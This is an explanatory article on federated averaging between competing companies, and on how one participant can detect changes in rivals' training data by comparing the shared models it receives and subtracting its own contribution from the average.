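# What a participant in federated averaging can learn about changes in the other participants' data

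## Federated averaging between competitors, and why a change in data can be a secret

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. The parties may be devices or whole organisations, and the definition in *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection authority (EDPS), covers both. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the trained copy to a server, which combines the copies and sends the result back. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, named the approach and introduced federated averaging (FedAvg), which is still the standard baseline algorithm.

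Participants in federated averaging keep their records to themselves but share a model. In every round, each participant receives a new model that depends partly on everyone else's data, so if one participant's data change, the model the others receive changes slightly too. This hardly matters when the participants are strangers with phones, but it may matter when they are companies in the same trade.

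### One round

A neural network computes its output from the input and a long list of numbers called weights. To train the network, a computer adjusts these weights using small batches of examples. For each batch, it measures how wrong the model's outputs are (the loss), calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss (the gradient), and moves each weight a small step in that direction. It usually goes through the data several times.

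FedAvg wraps a server around this ordinary process. A round has four steps:

1. Each participant downloads the current global model, which is the same for all.
2. Each trains its copy on its own data for an agreed number of passes.
3. Each uploads the weights it has arrived at.
4. The server averages the uploaded copies, weight by weight, and the average becomes the next global model.

The average favours participants with more data. If participant $k$ has $n_k$ training examples out of $n$ in total, and $w_{t+1}^k$ stands for its copy after local training in round $t$, the next global model is

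$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

If two participants have 6,000 and 2,000 examples, their copies count for three quarters and one quarter of the average. If a weight is 0.40 in the first copy and 0.60 in the second after local training, its value in the global model is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45.

Averaging two neural networks doesn't generally produce a useful one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each on 600 images. The average of a pair performed badly if the two models had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model. FedAvg therefore sends every participant the same global model to start from in every round. Withholding it from a curious participant would mean leaving that participant out of the training.

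McMahan and colleagues also assumed that each participant's dataset stays fixed, and they listed data that change over time among the practical issues they did not address. The problem between competitors arises when the data change.

### Phones, organisations and rivals

The first large application was Google's phone keyboard, which learns to predict the next word from what people type. This kind of federation, called cross-device, has millions of participants with a few examples each. Phones drop in and out, and the server picks a random fraction of them for each round. A cross-silo federation joins a handful of organisations, each with plenty of data and computing power, and nearly all of them take part in every round. An observer can learn far more about the other participants in a cross-silo federation. If five companies hold equal amounts of data, for example, each contributes a fifth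 of every average.

Cross-silo federations are still fairly rare, according to interviews with 21 people who work on them at hospitals, banks, software firms and universities (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025, *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*). Few of the interviewees complained about communication overhead, which researchers often study. They talked about privacy law, persuading organisations to join, and trust between the parties.

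Trust is hardest to come by when the parties compete. Brunner and Montuoro (2024), in *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue*, treat this as a type of its own, which they call industrial federated learning: cross-silo in every respect, except that the participants are potential rivals. They expect the combination to be common, because joint training only pays if the participants' data are similar, and companies with similar data tend to be in the same business. (Other authors use the term more loosely. For Blumauer-Hießl (2025), in *Federated Learning Systems in the Industrial Internet of Things*, it covers machines spread over several factories, whoever owns them, though he too expects some participants to insist on choosing their partners.)

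Competing companies already train models this way. Five drug companies, AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, have jointly trained a version of OpenFold3, a model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together. According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, each company was to train on about 4,000 to 8,000 protein–drug pairs from its own library. Apheris, the Berlin firm that runs the platform, would then combine the local models and return the combined model to every company for another round. It is less clear whether the server used plain FedAvg. Apheris tested both FedAvg and DiLoCo, a method in which participants synchronise less often, on OpenFold3.

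These companies compete directly. Four of the five, for example, sell drugs for ulcerative colitis. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* notes that drug makers are known for guarding the protein structures they have worked out in their own laboratories, and the federated model was to be exclusive to the companies that supplied data. They joined to get a more accurate model. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the joint model beat the strongest public model by 10 and 11 percentage points on two measures of accuracy, and also beat every model trained further on one partner's data alone. A second federation, of AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, is now training a model to predict how tightly small molecules bind to their targets.

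The OpenFold3 run gave competitors little opportunity to detect changes in each other's data. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, every company prepared its dataset to a shared specification before training began, and training took about a month. Because the data was settled in advance, there were few changes for a rival to detect between rounds.

Factories, by contrast, produce data continuously, but the documented factory federations tend to join friendly parties. Siemens' *General, yet specific* (2026) describes one that improves the optical inspection of circuit boards at the company's own plants in Amberg and Erlangen. *Federated learning for network anomaly detection and visual quality control* (Hittmeyer, Specht and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of federated visual inspection across several factories that share production. A federation of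 competing manufacturers training on live production data is hypothetical for now, and Brunner and Montuoro present it that way.

### A new product at one manufacturer

In their scenario, a company sells monitoring devices to manufacturers of industrial components. Production is intricate, and manufacturers discover defective components only afterwards, at quality control. A model that predicted defects during production would let them stop the process and save time and material. So each manufacturer logs the process data and quality control result for every component, and the device company offers to run a federation in which the manufacturers train one defect model together.

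Call two of the customers A and B. Each trains for a number of rounds on its latest batch of data and then swaps in a newer batch. As long as B makes the same components in the same way, each batch is statistically much like the last, so the swap doesn't disturb training. Then B introduces a new component. Its workers lack practice with it, and the share of defective parts rises, say from 2% to 4%. (It could also fall, if B has slightly improved its process.) After the next swap, B's training data reflects the new defect rate. This changes the model copy B uploads and therefore the global model, which A downloads.

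A may have learned that something at B changed, and roughly when, even though A has seen none of B's records and B's data never left its premises. Brunner and Montuoro argue that the date is the valuable part, because A could use it to time the launch of its own new product. They write that a company might find it intolerable that a competitor could make an educated guess about its coming product lines well in advance. They concede that "intellectual property protection" would describe what is at stake better than "privacy", because the injured party is a company and the secret is a trend in its data. Such a leak may also matter under stock-exchange rules. Siemens counts the timestamps of production throughput at listed companies among the data that can amount to insider information, and recommends federated learning because such data then stay on site. But keeping the data on site would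 not hide a change in production that can be detected through the shared model.

The signal is ambiguous, because a worn tool or a bad delivery of raw material also raises the defect rate. But A is in the same trade, knows B's product cycle and reads the same trade press, so even an ambiguous signal may be enough for A to infer the cause.

### Kinds of change

$X$ denotes the features of an example (here the process data of one component) and $Y$ its label (defective or sound). $P(Y)$ is the share of each label, $P(X)$ is the mix of process conditions, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance of a defect under given conditions. The usual definitions distinguish three ways a dataset can change.

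| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | At manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | More parts are defective, but defective parts have the same process data as defective parts had before, and so do sound ones |
| Feature shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | B runs its machines hot more often; a part made at a given temperature is as likely to fail as before |
| Concept drift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | often $P(X)$ | The new component fails at temperatures that the old one tolerated |

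Brunner and Montuoro define distribution shift slightly differently, as any change in $P(X)$ or $P(Y)$ that leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. This matches the usual definition of feature shift but can conflict with that of label shift. Suppose half of B's defective parts and one in twenty of its sound parts have overheated. At a defect rate of 2%, an overheated part has a 17% chance of being defective. If the defect rate doubles while the overheating rates among defective and sound parts stay the same, that chance rises to 29%. $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed, although this is a textbook label shift. The discrepancy does little harm in experiments with images of handwritten digits, where the image almost determines the label whatever the mix of digits. It matters more in a factory, where process data are only weak evidence of a defect.

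They also exclude concept drift, arguing that participants who disagree about $P(Y \mid X)$ cannot learn a joint model, so everyone would notice. This is convincing for large disagreements, but a new component could easily cause a slight change in which conditions produce defects, and such a change need not ruin the joint model. The manufacturing example is probably a mixture of all three kinds of change, so results for pure label shift apply to it only in part.

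Research on federated learning has mostly focused on differences between participants that exist from the start. Participants' data usually differ because they come from different places. B, for example, may always have had more defects than A. Such a standing difference can slow training or spoil the joint model, and some methods deal with it by grouping participants with similar data. But the difference is present in every round, so comparing one round with the next does not reveal it. From here on, "distribution shift" always means a change over time within one participant's data.

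### What the attacker wants, and what it leaves alone

In this example, A is the attacker. It trains on its real data and uploads the resulting copy of the model without manipulating anything. The security literature calls such a participant "honest but curious". A also keeps the models it receives and compares their weights, how they process A's own data internally, and the direction in which they change from round to round. It needs no help from the server to do this. Its messages are the same as those of a participant that makes no such comparisons, so neither the server nor an auditor reading the traffic can tell the two apart. The two best-known protections are secure aggregation, which hides individual uploads from the server, and differential privacy, which adds noise. Secure aggregation is therefore designed to guard against the server rather than a participant like A.

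A's goal is modest too. It wants to know whether another participant's data distribution has shifted, and in which round, but does not try to reconstruct records. In a larger federation, A may not learn whose data changed, but Brunner and Montuoro think that a sudden shift among the competitors could still be worth knowing about.

The most obvious way for A to detect a change in B's data is to watch its own validation loss, the model's loss on examples kept out of training. Every participant already measures this to check that training is going well. If B's data changed drastically, the global model would suit A's components less well and A's validation loss would jump. A small shift may not noticeably affect the loss, because it is a single number that measures only how well the model predicts A's held-out examples, and those examples have not changed. The model's weights can move in many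 directions that barely change this number.

B also has reason to watch for a jump, because it could then withhold its update. If B still validates on old examples, it will notice a severe shift but upload as usual after a mild one. If B renews its validation examples together with its training data, it will probably notice nothing, because the test has shifted along with the model. Brunner and Montuoro infer that a shift B cannot see in its own validation is very unlikely to show up in A's. That is plausible when B keeps its old examples, but less so when B has renewed them, because A still tests on data from before the change and might see a drop that B cannot.

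Their first test, which used a single model and no federation, at least shows that validation can miss quite a large shift in the data. They trained a network for 20 passes on 6,700 images of digits, about half of them even. At the eleventh pass, they swapped in a set in which 80% of the digits were even. The swap did not show up in the validation loss, but it did show up in every comparison of the model's weights, internal representations and gradients from one pass to the next.

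## What a participant sees in each round

Manufacturer A can make the same comparisons inside a federation, using only what it receives through FedAvg and what it already has. It receives the global model as a complete, readable list of weights because it needs them to train the model. It also knows the network's architecture, the loss function, the learning rate and the agreed number of passes over the data, and it has its own records and uploads. A's information set consists of these items and anything it can compute from them.

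Storing the models takes little space. The largest network in Brunner and Montuoro's experiments has 1.2 million weights, which take up about 5 megabytes at standard precision, so the models from a run of 20 rounds fit in roughly 100 megabytes. A only has to save each model before starting its own training, which changes the weights and dilutes the other participants' influence on them.

A never receives B's upload or records, and it doesn't know when B will swap in a new batch. Brunner and Montuoro assume that A knows the number of participants, which is reasonable among a handful of companies. A also needs the dataset sizes to subtract its own contribution, but it often doesn't know how many records B has.

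### The server sees more

According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), both a curious participant and a curious server can inspect every message they receive without breaking the rules, but the participant receives messages only from the server and only in the rounds it joins, while the server can inspect messages from all rounds.

| | Participant A | Server |
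|---|---|---|
| Global model | In each round A joins | In every round |
| B's upload | Never | In every round, unless secure aggregation hides it |
| Dataset sizes | Its own, and others' if the federation discloses them | Normally all, to weight the average |
| Training records | Its own | None |

Most research on leaks from federated learning assumes the attacker has the server's view. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), for example, the server follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct training records from each client's update. The server can easily isolate that update by comparing the old global model with the model that the client uploads, as *NL-SME* (2025) explains. A can do this only for its own update. Some recent work starts from A's position, such as *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), which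 assumes a fully trusted server and curious clients who follow the protocol.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, measured how much less a participant can learn than the server because of its narrower view. They studied a different kind of leak, whether a given record was in the training data, in federations of four participants. Random guessing would be right half the time. On a set of small photographs, the server was right 85.1% of the time with one network and 79.2% with another, while a participant was right 73.1% and 72.2% of the time. On hospital records, the server was right 66.4% of the time and a participant 62.4%. On shopping records, the figures were 72.4% and 65.8%.

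The participant lost between 4 and 12 percentage points but still did clearly better than chance. The photograph results may overstate the participant's ability, because the participants' training sets overlapped in that experiment and one record could affect several uploads. Detecting a distribution shift is also a different task from recognising a record. But the comparison shows that an average of four models still contains usable information.

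A has an advantage over a typical server because it holds data from the same trade as B. This matters for the internal representations.

### Fixed data, changing model

A network is a chain of layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, each later layer turns the previous list into a new one, and the last layer produces the prediction. To obtain the internal representations, A feeds one of its own records into the global model and saves each layer's output. The network that Brunner and Montuoro used for census records has layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 2 units, so each record produces 122 numbers. A repeats this for a few hundred records and stores the results with the weights.

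A single unit in the global model might multiply two inputs by 0.40 and −0.10, add the results, and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a record of A's with inputs 2 and 3, it outputs 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If the two weights in the next global model are 0.43 and −0.05, the same record gives 0.86 − 0.15 = 0.71. A's record hasn't changed, so the whole difference comes from the change in the model.

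In ordinary shift detection, a company keeps a finished model fixed and passes new data through it. If the outputs for this month's data are distributed differently from the outputs for the training data, the data have probably changed. Most such methods need data from before and after the shift, and A has neither for B. But A has a series of models, each influenced by B's data, so it keeps its own data fixed and passes them through the changing model. Validation does this too, as Brunner and Montuoro note, but A records the outputs of every layer.

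When the model is fixed and the data haven't shifted, the outputs differ only by sampling noise. In a federation, the model changes in every round because everyone is training it, so participant A can't treat change alone as a warning. A has to know how much the model usually changes and look for a departure from that. It must also keep using the same test records. If A renewed them whenever it renewed its training data, a change in its own factory could look like a change in someone else's.

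A's records must also resemble B's closely enough for the change in the model to affect its outputs on them. In the example above, a record with inputs 0 and 3 gives zero under both sets of weights, because the sum is negative both times. A would learn nothing about the change from that record. Something similar could happen on a larger scale if B's new component ran at temperatures that A's machines never reach. The model's outputs might change a lot at those temperatures without changing for A's components.

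Brunner and Montuoro expect the condition to hold for the same reason they expect rivals to federate at all. This is plausible, but their experiments can't confirm it because they split each dataset at random between the participants, which ensured that the attacker's data matched the others'.

Even so, A needs much less than an attacker looking for something specific. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a participant that finds out whether other people's training photos show a particular person. That participant needs its own photos of the person and has to train a classifier on the model updates produced by photos with and without them. A can compute representations without labels and compare weights without any records, but it learns only that something changed, not what changed.

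### Why the difference between two models is only roughly a gradient

A's third observation is the direction in which the global model moves. Write $\theta_0$ for the untrained model that the server sends out at the start of round 1, and $\theta_r$ for the average it computes at the end of round $r$. The approximate gradient for round $r$ is

$$g_r = \theta_{r-1} - \theta_r .$$

In one special case, this is an exact gradient multiplied by the learning rate. Suppose every participant takes a single training step, using its whole dataset at once. If $p_k$ is participant $k$'s share of all the data, $F_k$ its loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

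$$g_r = \eta \sum_k p_k \nabla F_k(\theta_{r-1}),$$

which is $\eta$ times the gradient on everyone's pooled data. McMahan and colleagues start from this case and arrive at FedAvg by letting each participant take more steps before the server averages.

With more steps, the formula changes. Participant $k$ takes its first step from $\theta_{r-1}$, but it takes the second from wherever the first one led, and so on. If $\theta_{k,j}$ is its copy after $j$ steps, $b_{k,j}$ the batch it uses next and $T_k$ its number of steps, then

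$$g_r = \eta \sum_k p_k \sum_{j=0}^{T_k-1} \nabla F_k(\theta_{k,j};\, b_{k,j}) .$$

A sees only the total. Each participant adds up its gradients over many batches, and the server then averages these sums across participants. The intermediate models never leave the participants' computers. The learning rate also scales the total, so $g_r$ would shrink if the federation lowered the rate partway through, even if nobody's data changed.

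The number of steps is usually large. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023) gives it as the number of passes times the number of batches per pass. Two passes over 6,700 examples in batches of 32 take 420 steps.

The more steps a participant takes, the less the sum of those steps resembles the gradient at any one model. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, measured this mismatch for one participant training a small image network. They used the private images and all the intermediate models to compute the gradient at every point along the way, then picked the gradient closest in direction to the accumulated update. That gradient was about 13 degrees from the update's direction after 100 steps and about 17 degrees after 250.

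The mismatch is a serious obstacle to reconstructing images. An older attack that treats the update as a single gradient did much worse than Ghosh and Bhattacharya's attack, which estimates the path between the two models. The mismatch matters less for A, because A compares one approximate gradient with another. If everyone keeps the same learning rate and number of passes, the distortion should be similar from round to round and largely cancel out in the comparison.

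The server can also use the approximate gradient to train the model. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, call it a "pseudo-gradient". They prove that, under the usual assumptions, training still converges when the server feeds it into any of several standard optimisation methods as if it were a real gradient.

A can also compute the difference between its own upload and the average that comes back. This difference measures how far the others' copies ended up from A's, but it also changes whenever A's own data change. *FedOBP* (2026) uses it for a different purpose, estimating the global gradient to tailor models to individual participants.

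### More passes over the data

More local passes make $g_r$ a worse approximation of a gradient. They may still make it a better detector of shifts.

If a model has a single weight $x$ and B's loss is $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(x - x^*)^2$, then $x^*$ is the best value for B's data. Each step takes B a fraction $\eta\mu$ of the remaining distance towards $x^*$, so after $T$ steps B has covered a fraction $1 - (1-\eta\mu)^T$ of the whole distance. If a change in B's data moves $x^*$, B's upload moves by that same fraction of the change in $x^*$. For $\eta\mu = 0.01$, the fraction is 1% after one step, 63% after 100 steps and 98% after 400.

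The random choice of batches adds noise, which also builds up. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for losses with this kind of bowl shape, the variance of the noise grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The typical size of the noise therefore grows no faster than the square root of that number. The effect of the shift at first grows in proportion to the number of steps, so in this example more local training makes the shift easier to detect, up to a limit.

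Real networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, and averaging participants' copies that have drifted far apart may produce a model that behaves erratically. Brunner and Montuoro used two local passes in all their federated experiments, so their results don't show whether adding local passes would hide changes in a participant's data. An operator shouldn't assume that it would.

### Adam and other optimisers

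So far each training step has been the gradient times the learning rate. Many participants instead use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. With Adam, the sum in $g_r$ consists of rescaled gradients.

The rescaling can turn the update's direction by a large angle. Suppose the gradients for two weights are 0.1 and −0.001. Plain gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first weight. Adam's first step, with its running averages starting at zero, moves both weights by the same distance because it divides each gradient by its own size. The two directions are about 44 degrees apart.

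Using Adam could help or hinder A. It makes weights with small gradients move more, and some of those weights may respond to a shift while others mostly carry noise. It also hides changes in the overall size of the gradients. If B's gradients all doubled, Adam's first step would stay the same. But Adam does not always hide shifts, since Brunner and Montuoro used it in the single-model test and the shift showed up in every comparison.

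Whether participants keep or reset their running averages between rounds also matters, and federations differ on this. Wang and colleagues recommend resetting them at the start of every round, and *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) does so. In *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026), each participant keeps its averages and shares only the weights. *Correcting Before Adapting* (2025) also keeps them, on the grounds that the first steps after a reset use only a few fresh gradients.

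If B keeps its averages, its old data still affect its new updates. At Adam's usual settings, the old data account for only about half a per cent of the average of gradients 50 steps after the swap. The average of squared gradients changes more slowly, and after a round of 420 steps, about two thirds of it still comes from before the swap. The effect of a shift on the step sizes may therefore spread over several rounds, which would make the jump less abrupt.

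These averages normally stay with each participant. A federation could instead have the server average them across participants and send the result back with the model. Wang and colleagues object that this would double or triple the communication. It would also give A more information, because A would receive an average of everyone's recent gradients along with the weights.

The server may use an optimiser too. With server momentum, a variant that Reddi and colleagues study, the server mixes each round's average movement with those of earlier rounds. At a common setting, the latest round makes up only a tenth of the mix, so a shift in B's data would enter the global model gradually. This gives B little protection, because if A knows the mixing factor $\beta$ and has two successive mixed movements $m_{r-1}$ and $m_r$, it can recover the latest round's average movement as $(m_r - \beta m_{r-1})/(1-\beta)$.

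### When a shift becomes visible

Suppose B first trains on shifted data in round $s$. The first average affected by the shift is $\theta_s$, which A receives at the start of round $s+1$. Everything A received earlier, including the model it trained in round $s$, was computed before the shift.

| Start of round | Model A receives | Weights and representations to compare | Approximate gradients to compare |
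|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\theta_0$, untrained | none | none |
| 2 | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_1$ with $\theta_0$ | none yet, only $g_1$ |
| 3 | $\theta_2$ | $\theta_2$ with $\theta_1$ | $g_2$ with $g_1$ |
| $s+1$ | $\theta_s$, the first affected by the shift | $\theta_s$ with $\theta_{s-1}$ | $g_s$ with $g_{s-1}$ |
| $s+2$ | $\theta_{s+1}$ | $\theta_{s+1}$ with $\theta_s$ | $g_{s+1}$ with $g_s$, both after the shift |

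A needs two successive models to compare weights or representations, and three to compare approximate gradients, because each gradient is the difference between two models. This requirement delays A only at the beginning of the run. Once A has saved enough earlier models, the shift appears in all three comparisons as soon as $\theta_s$ arrives.

Brunner and Montuoro count the opening rounds in two ways. In their main text, A saves the first model in round 1, then compares weights and computes its first approximate gradient in round 2. In the caption to their timeline, A gets its first useful weights in round 2 and its first approximate gradient in round 3. The counts probably differ because the text starts from $\theta_0$ and the caption from $\theta_1$, the first model that contains anything from the other participants. Anyone lining up logs from a real federation may find a similar discrepancy,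 because McMahan and colleagues' pseudo-code creates a model $w_0$ but sends out $w_1$ in round 1. The averaging formula earlier also uses that notation, in which every index is one higher than here.

The choice makes little practical difference. Networks change so much in their first few rounds that A would struggle to recognise a shift then anyway, and Brunner and Montuoro introduced their shifts in round 11 at the earliest.

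A can see the effect of B's new data one round after B trains on it, which may be well after B changed its production. If B launches a component on 1 March, swaps in a new batch of records on 15 March and trains for one round a day, A can see the effect on 16 March. A can then date the swap, but can place the launch only somewhere in the period that the new batch covers, so A's estimate of the launch date is less precise if B renews its data less often.

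### Missed rounds and partial models

All this assumes that A receives every model in full. That is normal in a cross-silo federation. In a cross-device federation, according to Avent and colleagues, a phone will probably take part in a given training task only once. It then has only one model and no other to compare it with.

If A misses one model in the middle of a run, it loses two comparisons of weights and three of approximate gradients. A can partly fill the gap by comparing the models on either side, but that difference covers two rounds of training, so it will be larger than usual even without a shift. If there was a shift, A can't tell which of the two rounds it happened in.

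Gaps between observed rounds matter less to an attacker who is looking for individual records. Nasr and colleagues had limited computing power, so they gave their curious server only five snapshots of the training. The server reached the 85.1% accuracy on photographs with snapshots taken 50 rounds apart, late in training. The records were the same in every round, so the server had another chance to find them with each snapshot. A, however, is looking for a change at a particular time, so it needs the models from just before and just after that change.

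A participant may also receive only part of each update. Melis and colleagues tested this with two parties who trained a text classifier together and exchanged gradients after every batch. One party tried to infer where the people who wrote the other party's texts came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 with all the gradients and 0.84 with only a tenth of them. When it tried to infer the writers' gender, the same reduction lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.90. A change in the data evidently affects many weights, so a fraction of them may be enough to reveal it. However, their attacker saw one party's gradients for one batch at a time, which is a much clearer signal than A receives.

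When the model is large, participants often freeze its original weights and train small added components called adapters. LoRA, the best-known kind, represents the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables, and participants exchange only the thin tables. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, thin tables of width 8 hold 16,000 numbers in total, compared with a million in the full table.

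When participants train only adapters on a frozen model, A's weights and approximate gradients cover only the adapters. A can still compute complete representations of its records, because it also has the frozen model and can run them through the model and adapters together. A shift in B's data can still affect what A receives, since B's data can change only the adapters and A receives all of them.

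*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that adapters carry a lot of information. It tests whether a server can reconstruct private images from the adapters of an image model, with 16 images per participant and two to eight local steps. One of the attacks did only slightly worse after several steps than after one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The server saw each participant's upload separately, whereas A receives only the average.

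A would lose more information if each participant kept some layers private, as in some methods for personalised models. It could still run its records through the shared layers, but it would never see how B's data affected B's private ones. The last layers are a natural choice to keep private, and in Brunner and Montuoro's single-model test they generally reacted most to the shift.

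## Removing one's own contribution from the average

Every global model that A receives includes A's own contribution. In a two-party federation with equal datasets, half of each weight comes from A's last upload, so even changing the order of batches in A's training changes the global model. A has a copy of that upload, so it can subtract its contribution and examine what the others sent.

*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, a 2020 survey, describes this subtraction as a tool for a malicious participant who wants to replace the global model. Late in training the updates hardly change between rounds, so this participant can subtract its own contribution from the last global model and estimate fairly well what the others will send next. A can use the same subtraction to observe the others without trying to replace the model.

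### The formula

Suppose $N$ participants have equally large datasets. Write $a_r$ for A's upload in round $r$ and $o_r$ for the others' average, the mean of the other $N-1$ uploads. The server computes

$$\theta_r = \frac{a_r + (N-1)\,o_r}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad o_r = \frac{N\theta_r - a_r}{N-1}.$$

A does this for every weight in the network. A must pair $\theta_r$, which arrives at the start of round $r+1$, with the copy it uploaded in round $r$.

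If three participants, A, B and C, upload 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74 for a single weight, the global value is their mean, 0.62. A then computes (3 × 0.62 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.68, which is the mean of B's and C's values.

With two participants the formula becomes $2\theta_r - a_r$, and the result is B's upload itself, exact except for rounding. A never receives that upload, but it can calculate it. This holds under secure aggregation too, since, as Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, point out, the participants still get the aggregate. In a two-party federation with secure aggregation, A therefore sees B's model and the server doesn't. With three or more participants, A gets only a mean, and 0.68 could just as well come from two uploads of 0.68. (Separating the others from one another is a harder problem, which comes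 later.)

If the datasets differ in size, let $w$ be A's share of all the training examples. Then

$$\theta_r = w\,a_r + (1-w)\,o_r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad o_r = \frac{\theta_r - w\,a_r}{1-w},$$

where $o_r$ now weights the others by their dataset sizes. If A, B and C have 100, 200 and 300 examples, the same three uploads give a global value of 0.66. A's share is one sixth, and the others' average is (0.66 − 0.50/6) / (5/6) = 0.692.

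Another way to write this is

$$o_r = \theta_r + \frac{w}{1-w}\,(\theta_r - a_r).$$

A starts at the global model and moves away from its own upload. The fraction $w/(1-w)$ is the number of A's examples divided by the number of everyone else's, here 100/500. So A needs to know how many examples the others have in total, but not how many each of them has.

### The others' update

The approximate gradient $g_r = \theta_{r-1} - \theta_r$ also contains A's share. To find out what the others' training did, A has to compare their average with the model they started from. Everyone started round $r$ from $\theta_{r-1}$, so the others' approximate gradient is

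$$h_r = \theta_{r-1} - o_r .$$

Suppose the weight in the equal-sized example was 0.60 before the round. The others raised it to 0.68 on average, while A lowered it to 0.50. The global value rose by 0.02, to 0.62, which is a quarter of the others' average increase because A's change was in the opposite direction.

It is tempting to subtract one extracted average from the next instead, since A has them all on file. That gives the wrong answer:

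$$o_{r-1} - o_r = h_r + w\,(o_{r-1} - a_{r-1}).$$

The extra term reintroduces A's own previous upload. If A had uploaded 0.52 in the previous round and the others had averaged 0.64, the global value would have been 0.60, as above. The extracted average would then rise by only 0.04, from 0.64 to 0.68, although the others' training moved the weight by 0.08.

Melis and colleagues write each participant's update in federated averaging as the difference between its two latest uploads. Summed over all participants, these differences give the correct total, because each round's uploads average to that round's global model. But an individual difference doesn't describe that participant's training, which starts from the global model rather than from its own last upload. Subtracting one participant's difference from the total therefore doesn't leave the sum of the others' updates. Kerkouche and colleagues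 write the new global model as the old one plus the weighted updates, which is a safer starting point.

Brunner and Montuoro don't specify which subtraction they used. In their timeline, the first gradient comes one round after the first weights. That would fit the less accurate version, which needs two extracted averages, while $h_r$ needs only one. But the way they count rounds could also explain the delay.

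Like $g_r$, $h_r$ is exactly a gradient scaled by the learning rate only if every participant takes a single plain gradient step. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) notes that a server can then compute the pooled gradient without seeing any individual update. A can also compute the pooled gradient and then remove its own gradient from it.

### Subtract first, then run the data

A can't apply the formula to internal representations. It has to subtract the weights, load the result into the network and pass its records through that network.

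In a two-party federation, suppose a unit outputs zero, as before, when its weighted sum is negative. For one of A's records, the sum is −0.20 in A's copy and 0.40 in B's, so the outputs are 0 and 0.40. In the global model, the sum and the output are both 0.10. If A estimated B's output by subtracting outputs, it would get 2 × 0.10 − 0 = 0.20. If A subtracts the weights first and then computes the unit's output, it gets the correct value, 0.40.

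With two participants, the extracted network is a model that B trained. With more, it is an average of the other participants' models, and nobody has ever run that average. But those models all started from the same weights, and McMahan and colleagues found that averaging works under this condition.

### A wrong number of participants

If A assumes $N'$ equal participants when there are really $N$, it computes $\theta_r + (\theta_r - a_r)/(N'-1)$. The right answer has $N$ in place of $N'$, so the error is

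$$(\theta_r - a_r)\left(\frac{1}{N'-1} - \frac{1}{N-1}\right).$$

In the three-party example with equal datasets, $\theta_r - a_r$ is 0.12.

| A assumes | Extracted value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 participants | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| 3 participants (correct) | 0.68 | 0 |
| 4 participants | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| 10 participants | 0.633 | −0.047 |
| No subtraction at all | 0.62 | −0.06 |

(That the first row equals C's upload is a coincidence of these numbers.)

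If A overestimates the number of participants, subtracting its own contribution still leaves a smaller error than not subtracting, however large the overestimate. Underestimating can make the error larger. In a federation of five, if A assumes there are only two participants, its error is three times what it would be if it just used the global model. Subtraction reduces the error as long as the assumed number of *other* participants is more than half the true number.

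The same reasoning covers wrong weights. If A uses a share $w'$ in place of $w$, it gets

$$\kappa\,o_r + (1-\kappa)\,a_r, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-w}{1-w'} .$$

With datasets of 100, 200 and 300 examples, an attacker who weights all three participants equally computes 0.74 for the others' average instead of the correct value, 0.692. The global value, 0.66, is closer to the correct value.

But a wrong weight matters less than these errors suggest when A is looking for a change. If A makes the same mistake in every round, $\kappa$ stays the same, and a shift in B's data still shows up in the result, scaled by $\kappa$, along with some of A's own contribution that A failed to remove or removed twice. A weight that changes between rounds without A's knowledge does confuse the comparison.

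### What subtraction adds

Subtraction gives A no new information, because A already had $\theta_r$ and $a_r$, and it can recompute $\theta_r$ from $o_r$ and $a_r$. Any test that works on the extracted average could in principle work on the global model and A's upload together. Subtraction helps in practice because simple measures of change take one model per round, and they work better once A has removed its own fluctuations from that model.

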